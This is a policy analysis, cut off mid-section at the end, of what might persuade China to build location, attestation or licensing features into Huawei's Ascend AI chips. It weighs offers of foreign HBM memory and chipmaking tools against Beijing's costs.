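# What could persuade China to build verifiable governance features into its own AI chips

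## What would China be asked to build into its AI chips, and why would it need a reason?

A governance feature is a function in or attached to an AI chip that lets someone other than the owner check or limit where the chip is or what the owner does with it. Researchers became interested in these features because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing, which runs on chips made in a small number of factories. In principle, a government could use the hardware to learn whether a rival was training a dangerous model or keeping an agreement about such training.

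The United States can get these features onto the chips its own firms design by making them a condition of export. It has no comparable legal power over the AI chips that China designs and makes, so those will carry governance features only if the Chinese government agrees.

### China's chips, and the reach of American law

Large-scale AI work runs on accelerators, chips that do many simple multiplications at once. An accelerator has two core parts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Logic dies, which are flat pieces of silicon, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic, feeds it data through thousands of tiny wires. When the memory is too slow or too scarce, the logic sits idle.

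China's domestic AI accelerators are AI chips designed by Chinese firms. The best known are the Ascend chips, designed by Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces their logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is beginning to supply their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's Chinese rivals include Cambricon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two firms were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia, the American market leader, retreated.

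These chips have not always been entirely Chinese. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and Korean memory inside the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. Export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to a country or require a government licence for it, have been cutting off these foreign supplies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that American rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made in foreign factories, which forces production into China. The rules also cover lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light, so SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are less precise than the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones its foreign competitors use. McGuire concluded in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware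 Net Assessment* that regulation has split chip production into two separate systems.

Because of that separation, American rules cannot put a feature on an Ascend chip. Nvidia needs export licences, so the Commerce Department can tell it what a chip must contain before the company can export it to a given country. In October 2023 the department asked for ideas for such features and suggested that it might exempt chips from some controls if their hardware could limit the training of worrying models. Huawei does not ask Washington for permission to sell to a Chinese cloud company. The United States does claim authority over advanced chips made abroad with American tools or software, but it can use that authority only to forbid transactions or cut off a factory's equipment, not to make SMIC add a circuit.

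### What the requests could be

The mildest request is location verification, a check that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the usual method. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. CNAS wanted to detect smuggling by confirming that an exported chip was not in China. With an Ascend chip, outsiders would check that it is still near the Chinese data centre where its owner declared it. The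 method cannot give a radius smaller than the chip's real distance from the server, so a precise check would need a trusted server close to the site, which usually means in China.

A timed reply proves little if another device can send it in the chip's place. Location checks therefore rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or activity, which an outsider can check. The chip typically leaves the factory with a secret key. When it starts up, its security hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs it with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Google already uses similar hardware to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. An outsider checking a Chinese data centre might learn that the device answering is a genuine Ascend 950 with a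 particular serial number, running a version of its built-in software that both governments have approved.

Workload verification checks that a computation, such as a training run, is what its operator declared. Suppose a Chinese laboratory declares that it trained a model of a certain size on 5,000 chips. Inspectors could compare the declaration with signed records of how much arithmetic the chips did, or repeat one saved stretch of the run to see whether the results match. They would learn that the run was the size the laboratory stated, not a much larger project. CNAS expects that well-designed hardware could confirm such things without exposing code or data. Even then, inspectors would learn something about what the laboratory is working on, which a location check does not reveal.

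Location checks, attestation and workload checks can all be verification-only features, which report on a chip's use but cannot restrict or disable it. An enforcement feature can block a use or disable the chip. CNAS describes two enforcement designs. One caps how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which limits the size of a developer's training cluster. The other, offline licensing, gives the chip a permit that runs down as it works. When the permit runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner gets another. If an outside body issued permits for ninety days of work to a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the site would need that body's consent to keep running after that. Some proposals go as far as a kill-switch.

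How much of this an agreement would need is debatable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorises the measures in eight research proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of the eight rely on human inspectors at data centres, and seven rely on a registry of where chips are. Only four include verification mechanisms on the chip itself, and four include kill-switches. Chip features would most likely supplement inspection, and a proposal that asked Beijing for reporting alone would resemble many others in the literature.

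### A chip made by the party under inspection

Chinese accelerators would be harder for outsiders to verify than American exports. If Washington wants to check an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, it is checking a chip that an American company designed and installed the keys in. With an Ascend chip, the country under inspection would control the design, the factory and the keys. A dishonest maker could copy a key into many other devices, or build chips whose security hardware signs whatever Beijing wants. Outsiders could therefore trust a chip's signature only as much as they trust the factory that made it.

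*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes what it would take for countries to trust a dedicated security processor attached to each AI chip. The designers would justify each choice in an international review, every security processor would be independently tested, and the factories would have cameras and foreign representatives inside. Inspectors would also take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and examine them in great detail. If a cheat slips *n* doctored chips into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand sample, that chance is about 63 percent for 1,000 doctored chips and under 10 percent for 100, so sampling works against large-scale fraud but needs other safeguards for anything smaller.

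The nearest working precedent is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. As with nuclear material, a party to an agreement could leave some chips undeclared and outside the agreed checks, and no feature on a declared chip can reveal them.

### How much computing is at stake

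Estimates of Chinese chip output use different methods but roughly agree. Epoch AI, in an analysis updated in September 2026, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore also compares output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power on paper. By that measure Huawei makes 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range.

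Other estimates are lower. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Some of the difference arises because that estimate compares Huawei with all American production, while Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia alone. McGuire's central case for 2026 was under 3 percent of Nvidia's production, and 4 percent on assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei.

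All three estimates leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) attributes to Huawei about 700,000 of the roughly 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese designers have supplied to date. If its competitors kept the same share this year, including them would raise Epoch AI's figure from nearly 4 percent to about 5. Accounting for Huawei's weak software would lower the figure, since its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications indicate.

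China has a larger share of the world's AI computing power than of its production, because much of what it has came from abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States as of October 2026, and about 10 percent was in China, including the chips China made for itself. ChinaTalk put the computing power that China can use at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That count includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Without those, China's share drops to about 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's figure.

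ChinaTalk's breakdown also means that domestic chips supply only about a third of the computing power available to China. The rest comes from foreign hardware that Chinese firms bought legally, smuggled or rent. Governance features on every new Ascend would not cover any of that hardware or the domestic chips already in service. The largest sites are also small by American standards. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated in November that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

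### What agreeing would cost Beijing

The first drawback for China is exposure. Outsiders cannot now count China's chips precisely; ChinaTalk's analysts said they would be shocked if their own total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. That uncertainty benefits Beijing. Location checks would replace it with a register of how many accelerators China has and where they are, which would be as useful to foreign intelligence services as to any treaty body. Inspectors inside SMIC's factories would learn much more, including how well production is going at the company that American controls most aim to hold back. Beijing would also worry that a feature designed with foreign help contained a hidden means of access.

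Enforcement features would create the most obvious dependence, because whoever issues the permits can withhold them. Reporting features would create a milder dependence, since an outside body that certifies chips could refuse to certify them during an unrelated dispute. China is building its own chip industry in large part to reduce this kind of vulnerability. After spending years replacing American suppliers so that Washington cannot cut off its computing, the government would want a very good reason to give a foreign body a new way to cut it off.

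The features would also take time to build, and Huawei is in a hurry. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the Ascend 960 will go on sale in 2027. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company had brought the training version forward by three quarters while admitting that it could not meet demand. Outside review of each design would be hard to fit into that schedule. A cap on training that applied only to China would do it far more harm than a delay, because it would lock in a gap that Beijing is trying to close.

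The engineering is probably the smallest burden, though it is not trivial. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware does not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, as these features would. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough for international use and think that parts of the system, especially the tamper-proof enclosure, may need to be designed jointly from scratch. They give an illustrative overhead of 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, which they consider bearable.

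### Judging an offer

Against these costs, the features alone would give Beijing little that it could not get by checking its own chips privately. It would need something in return, or its own reason to want the checks. No government appears to have publicly proposed such an exchange. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare come from researchers, and their comparison deliberately covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. Any particular bargain is therefore hypothetical, whether it involves memory chips, chipmaking tools, matching requirements for American chips or trade concessions. Offering trade concessions would be linkage, which means making a deal on one issue depend on a deal on another.

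An offer has to be worth more to China than the drawbacks above, and one that would persuade it to build in location checks might fall far short of persuading it to build in a licence that can stop the chip. Many offers also lose value over time, because China is working to make for itself most of what Washington could sell it.

The United States also has to gain more from the checks than it gives up in the offer. Huawei produces a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so an American official could reasonably ask how much to concede to monitor so small a share. One answer is that an agreement limiting dangerous training could not work if it left out the chips most firmly under Beijing's control. But a concession that greatly increased China's computing power would also increase what the checks have to monitor.

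Each side also has to be able to trust the other to deliver, and the two sides would deliver over different periods. A shipment of memory or machinery is complete once it arrives, and the sender cannot easily take it back. Features on chips have to keep working for years, in buildings that the other side controls. Concessions such as tariff relief have the opposite weakness, since the government that grants them can withdraw them at any time. Much would depend on whether the parties could break an exchange into steps small enough that neither loses much if the other stops.

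## Would access to foreign memory chips persuade Beijing?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's scarcest component, and Chinese officials have reportedly asked Washington to make it easier to buy. That makes it an obvious thing to offer in exchange for governance features. But China is learning to make HBM itself, so the offer will probably be worth less each year.

### Why Huawei needs HBM, and what the rule forbids

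A language model answers a question in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches from memory. During decode, it writes the answer a fragment at a time and has to reread the model's billions of numerical weights for each one. A chip with slow memory can manage prefill but does badly at decode.

Huawei designed its 2026 chips around this problem. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic but different memory. The 950PR, which Huawei sells for prefill, reads 1.6 terabytes a second, and Epoch AI thinks its memory is close to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower kind found in phones. The 950DT has HBM and reads 4 terabytes a second, about as much as Nvidia's H100.

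Three companies dominate the world supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung took 50 and 33 percent of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18 percent, according to market figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). American export rules apply to all three, so Washington can offer China access to memory that is mostly made in Korea.

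The US Commerce Department announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the threshold just above HBM2E, an older generation. But Chinese firms bought huge quantities of HBM2E before the deadline, which suggests they expected to lose access to it too.

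The rule covers memory sold by itself. When memory is attached to a processor, American rules generally classify the package by the processor. So the H200, an Nvidia chip that the Trump administration said in December 2025 it would let China buy, can contain HBM3E that, as McGuire points out, nobody may ship to China separately. Smugglers also exploit this exception. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which described a firm that designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging companies elsewhere in Asia bond Korean memory to these processors, the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and couriers carry them over the border in luggage. Workshops on the mainland then melt the solder to recover the memory and discard the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way.

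### How tight the shortage is

Epoch AI estimated where Huawei gets the memory for the roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects the company to make in 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

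Epoch AI considers the exact mix uncertain and the smuggling figures speculative. Even so, only about one Ascend in six will have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

Memory seems to limit Huawei's production of AI chips more than logic dies do. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the memory maker CXMT would produce enough high-bandwidth memory for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory if all of China's leading-edge logic capacity went to Ascend chips. That figure is an upper bound, since phones and other AI chips need the same factories, but it is far above what Huawei is making.

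Prices also reflect the scarcity. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller rivals had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E sold in China for several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. If a unit means one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, compared with the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves and told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. These accounts come mostly from anonymous dealers and customers and give no shipment volumes, so the $4,000 price is better evidence that some buyers are desperate than of a normal market price.

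### The request of August 2025

Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Chinese officials told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted the US to relax its HBM export controls as part of a trade deal before a possible Trump-Xi summit. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither government responded to requests for comment.

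Patel and colleagues treated the request as genuine. Because Beijing was not asking for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, they concluded that China, too, saw memory as its bottleneck. By their account, Beijing also wanted looser controls on the tools for making HBM, which would be a more lasting gain than the memory itself.

Beijing made the request during a trade negotiation in which it had other things to offer. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, noted at the time that Beijing had already linked its rare-earth exports to American technology restrictions, and expected it to tie the memory request to a summit or to large purchases of American goods. None of these accounts mentions governance features. If Washington asked for them in return for memory, it would be seeking something Beijing had not offered, and Beijing might propose buying American goods such as soybeans instead.

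American critics opposed any relaxation of the controls. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes an insider who told the Financial Times that "Relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC". Patel and colleagues argued that the controls had kept Huawei from running Chinese AI models on Ascend chips at scale, and that a China with enough memory would also be better able to export AI hardware. RANE agreed that easier access to HBM would help Huawei compete abroad. The critics' argument is strong because memory is the scarcest part. Huawei already has the chip designs, the customers and access to a factory, so it can use each HBM stack it receives in a working accelerator.

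Washington had not granted the request by November 2026, when Stan reported that the rules still barred both Korean companies from selling HBM to China. It had been more willing to allow sales of finished American chips. Beijing has reason to prefer the memory, because imported Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's, while imported memory lets Huawei sell more chips, which means more engineers write software for them. RANE attributed China's warnings against Nvidia's H20 chip to its drive to strengthen domestic chipmakers.

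### What China can make or find for itself

China's easiest alternative, its stockpile of HBM, is nearly gone. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks that Chinese buyers had acquired, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. The buyers got 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what is left in 2026. The remaining stacks would be of little use in newer chips anyway, because they are mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, and even the smaller version of the 950DT needs faster 24-gigabyte stacks.

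CXMT is China's main hope for replacing foreign memory chips. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*, the company was making HBM3E in small quantities at the end of August, and Cambricon and Alibaba's chip arm were testing it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One said that the Chinese version performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and one expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

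Huawei also has its own HBM but has not said who manufactures it, and no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját HBM-memóriával válaszol a Huawei a szankciókra* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a better design at a chip conference in San Francisco in February, with double the density of data connections between memory and processor. The new design will not help much until a factory can make it reliably.

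The forecasts still point to rapid growth. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, Huawei will be increasingly held back by its weak processors, which extra memory will not fix.

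A given shipment will therefore give Washington less influence the longer it waits. One million foreign stacks would roughly match all the Chinese HBM that goes into Ascend chips this year, since 240,000 chips with four stacks each use 960,000. By the end of 2028, the same million would be at most about a third as large relative to Huawei's domestic supply, even if CXMT never improved its yields and Huawei had to share more of CXMT's output with rivals.

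An offer of more advanced memory would stay attractive to Beijing for longer. The Investor, a Korean business outlet, cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind the leaders, and notes that Samsung and SK Hynix have moved on to HBM4. Huawei plans to give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI thinks will need something between HBM3E and HBM4. China may still struggle to make that in quantity when it can make plenty of HBM3. But newer memory would also help Huawei more, so offering it would be a larger concession for Washington.

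### What a shipment of memory would add

Suppose Washington allowed China to buy 4 million memory stacks that fit the Ascend 950DT. That quantity is hypothetical, but the other figures come from Epoch AI. Each chip takes four stacks, so that would be enough for 1 million chips. A 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so the chips would provide about 505,000 H100-equivalents.

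The American stock is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, and other American owners hold additional chips.

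| Stacks released | Ascend 950DTs enabled | H100-equivalents | Share of the five US firms' stock | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250,000 | 126,000 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 4 million | 1 million | 505,000 | 3.6% | 57% |
| 13 million | 3.25 million | 1.64 million | 12% | 187% |

Memory is attractive to bargain with because releasing 4 million stacks would add more than half a year's production at Huawei but very little relative to what American companies own.

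Some chips fail when the factory joins logic to memory, which would lower these numbers. Epoch AI assumed that 80 percent of Huawei's earlier chips survived this step, and at that rate 4 million stacks would yield 800,000 chips, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The American stock has also grown a great deal since 2025, and 505,000 H100-equivalents is only about 2 percent of what Epoch AI forecasts Nvidia alone will make this year. But H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and leave out memory speed. A 950DT reads memory about as fast as an H100, so for decode, the slow part of running a chatbot, 1 million of them would be closer to 1 million H100s than to half a million.

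At the Shenzhen broker's prices, each stack costs at least $3,000 more than it did a year ago, so 4 million legal stacks at the old price would save Chinese buyers at least $12 billion. The actual saving would surely be smaller, because a release of this size would bring the smugglers' price down, but the shipment would probably still be worth a lot of money to China.

The United States might also lose computing power, a loss the table does not include. HBM is scarce, and Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia is cutting the memory on next year's flagship because of limited supply and rising prices. Nvidia's chips currently have about 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. If all 4 million stacks came out of Nvidia's share, it would lose nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents while Huawei gained half a million. The loss would be smaller if SK Hynix and Samsung had spare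 capacity, or sent China an older generation of HBM that Nvidia no longer wants for its newest products.

### A metered supply

A single shipment would give Huawei the memory before anyone could tell whether the features worked. It would be better to deliver the memory in instalments and make each one depend on outsiders' checks of the chips. The scheme below is an illustration.

The 4 million stacks arrive in eight quarterly deliveries of 500,000. Washington sends the first on credit. If one chip in five fails in packaging, Huawei can make 100,000 working 950DTs from that delivery. Each chip carries a verification-only feature, such as a location check, and outsiders use attestation and random sampling to confirm that it is there. Every chip that passes earns Huawei five more stacks, four to build another chip and one to cover packaging failures. The next delivery is 500,000 stacks if all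 100,000 chips pass, or 300,000 if only 60,000 do.

Under this arrangement, Washington risks one delivery at a time. If China took the first 500,000 stacks and refused to go further, it would have gained about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a third of one percent of the five American firms' stock at the end of 2025. China also risks little. If Washington stopped the deliveries, Huawei would keep every chip it had built. China could not take back what outsiders had learned about how many chips there were and where they were, but it could stop sharing more.

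Negotiators would have to decide which chips earn Huawei more memory. If only chips built with the delivered memory earned more stacks, the scheme would cover about 400,000 chips a year, and most of Huawei's output would carry no feature. They could instead award stacks for every Ascend chip that passed, including the 950PR, which has no HBM. At two stacks per chip, putting the feature on all 1.5 million Ascends Huawei makes in a year would earn 3 million stacks, enough for about 600,000 more 950DTs after breakage. Washington would then get checks on chips that Huawei would have made anyway, which is a much better return, though the additional 950DTs would still add about 300,000 H100-equivalents a year.

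Memory is well suited to delivery in instalments because each stack goes into one chip, so Huawei always needs more. Washington could stop the supply without having to recover anything from China, but this would affect only future chips. Those already built would keep working, and after the last delivery Beijing could order their owners to ignore the location checks and lose nothing. To prevent that, the deliveries would need to have no fixed end, and each would have to depend on continued reports from the chips already in service as well as reports from the new ones.

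Even an open-ended scheme would work only while Huawei was short of memory. Buyers stockpile quickly when they expect a cut-off, as in December 2024, when Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in a month. If deliveries outpaced Huawei's chip production, it could build a reserve, and a threat to stop the supply would put little pressure on it for a year or more. Each delivery should therefore be no larger than Huawei can use in a quarter.

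Inspectors would also have to account for broken stacks. The 500,000 stacks in one delivery could make 125,000 chips if nothing broke. If 20 percent of the packages failed but Huawei reported 40 percent, it could present 75,000 chips for inspection and hide 25,000. Requiring Huawei to return the broken packages would close much of that gap.

Beijing would have doubts about relying on a foreign supply that Washington could cut, having seen American policy change before. It might also worry that cheap Korean memory could take orders from CXMT, which needs customers while it learns to make HBM well, and the Chinese government might limit its purchases for that reason. The most natural course for China would be to use foreign memory as a stopgap while it keeps expanding its own production.

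Access to foreign memory chips would probably be enough to make location checks on new chips worth considering for Beijing. It would be a poor trade for an enforcement feature, because China would be giving outsiders power over Huawei's installed chips for years in return for a component it expects to make itself.

Timing would be a problem even for location checks. The Ascend 960 is probably too close to release to change, so a feature that needed new hardware might have to wait for the 970 in late 2028. Washington could begin deliveries earlier in return for a register of serial numbers and inspections, then require the feature when the 970 arrived. But it would be sending memory in the years when Huawei needs it most, and by the time it required the feature, CXMT would be making three times as much HBM as it does now.

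## Would access to chipmaking tools persuade Beijing?

A foreign lithography machine can make chips for decades, while a stack of foreign memory goes into only one chip. Beijing would therefore have more reason to want chipmaking tools than memory in the long run, and Washington would be more reluctant to let China have them. The tools should also become more valuable to Huawei as Chinese memory output grows, because Epoch AI expects weak processors to increasingly limit the company by 2028.

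### Why advanced chips are harder to make without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate and shrinks the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer, adds new material and repeats the process dozens of times. The narrowest line the machine can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k* is a process factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.3.

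The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. These immersion machines can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33 and can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

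The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip, the generation SMIC has used for Ascend processors, is about 20 nanometres wide. Immersion DUV cannot print that in a single exposure, so SMIC uses multi-patterning. The company prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and strips away the originals, leaving two narrow lines for each coarse one. Further exposures cut the lines to length, and each must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. A layer that needs one EUV exposure may need three or four with DUV, plus extra etching and cleaning.

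Each extra step can introduce defects that ruin a chip, and AI chips are most affected because they are large. In a simple model, the share of good dies is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose extra steps raise *D* from 0.1 to 0.3. The share of good dies then falls from 90 to 74 percent for a phone chip of one square centimetre, but from 55 to 17 percent for an AI die of six square centimetres. These defect rates are illustrative, not measurements from SMIC.

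### What the three governments forbid

Most of the tools that China cannot yet replace come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The three governments all restrict sales, but their rules for machines already in China differ.

| Country | Main toolmakers | New advanced tools | Servicing at advanced Chinese factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Forbidden | Forbidden |
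| Netherlands | ASML | No EUV sales; immersion DUV needs a licence | Allowed |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon | Needs a licence | Allowed |

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American controls extend well beyond lithography to deposition tools, which lay down thin films; etchers, which cut into them; and inspection equipment. American firms cannot service these tools at the restricted factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff there.

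Congress may soon close that gap. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from April, would give allies 150 days to adopt controls as strict as America's. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply its own through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers every immersion DUV machine, and its definition of servicing includes remote help, software updates and training.

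The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

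That change could decide whether Washington has anything to offer. ChinaTalk's analyst argued that under the original bill, a president could no longer trade away the tool controls in negotiations with China. A licence requirement would let officials allow servicing for a few months at a time and refuse to renew it. But the April text also set a policy of denying such licences, and if the final law does the same, Washington will have little to bargain with.

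### Servicing and spare parts

The smallest offer would be to keep China's existing chipmaking machines running. This would add no new capacity, and China already gets this service from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Washington could let American engineers service the machines again, or promise not to cut off engineers from allied countries. That promise would have value only because of the MATCH Act, and Beijing might well see it as a threat presented as a concession.

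Analysts disagree about how much China would lose without foreign service. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that losing service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk expect tools to fail within one year. ChinaTalk's own analyst is more sceptical, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and Chinese factories could hire them away with higher salaries.

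Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers that produce DUV light wear out and usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. But the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry.

The number of machines still working would depend heavily on those local repairs. If, for example, one machine in four failed for good each year without foreign service, 42 percent would still work after three years. If Chinese engineers could save half of those that would otherwise fail each year, 67 percent would still work.

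Even the worse case might not reduce Ascend production at first. Forty-two percent of Patel and colleagues' upper bound of 5 million Ascend 910Cs would still be 2.1 million, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Beijing could protect AI chip production by cutting phone chip production. The memory maker CXMT, which also prints its chips with DUV machines, has no such spare capacity, so losing service on its machines would hurt Chinese AI much sooner.

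Tool servicing is the easiest of the tool concessions to withdraw. The machines constantly need parts and calibration, so stopping service puts a whole factory's output at risk. For example, a deal could give named factories six-month service permits, renewed as long as outsiders could confirm that new Ascend chips carried working location checks. As with memory, suppliers would have to send parts in small batches to prevent stockpiling, and a cut-off would not affect Ascend chips already in data centres.

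### More DUV machines

New DUV machines would add capacity. Suppose a machine makes 1 million exposures a year, SMIC needs 50 exposures per wafer, and each wafer holds 90 AI dies, of which 30 percent work. These are round assumptions, not reported figures. One machine would print 20,000 wafers a year and yield 540,000 good dies, enough for 270,000 Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. That is nearly a fifth of the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the machine could keep printing them for decades.

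Huawei could not use that many dies today, because 270,000 Ascend 910Cs would need more than 2 million HBM stacks. Extra machines would help more at the memory maker CXMT, or at SMIC once China has enough memory. The April text of the MATCH Act also covers the tools that cut and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. Access to those tools would relieve the HBM shortage more directly.

Neither ASML nor any government could realistically recover a machine after delivery. They could stop servicing it, so the sale would give them the same leverage as a service contract, but over a larger fleet. Washington could limit the risk by releasing one machine at a time, each after a year of successful checks. Even so, a single machine would be a much bigger step than the quarterly memory deliveries, because it would add capacity every year without Washington deciding again.

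### EUV machines

EUV machines would give Huawei a practical way to make much better processors, which more DUV machines cannot do. SMIC could print the hardest layers in far fewer steps, get more good chips from each wafer, and move to generations where multi-patterning with DUV becomes very expensive. The benefit would take years because a factory has to redesign its whole process around the new machine.

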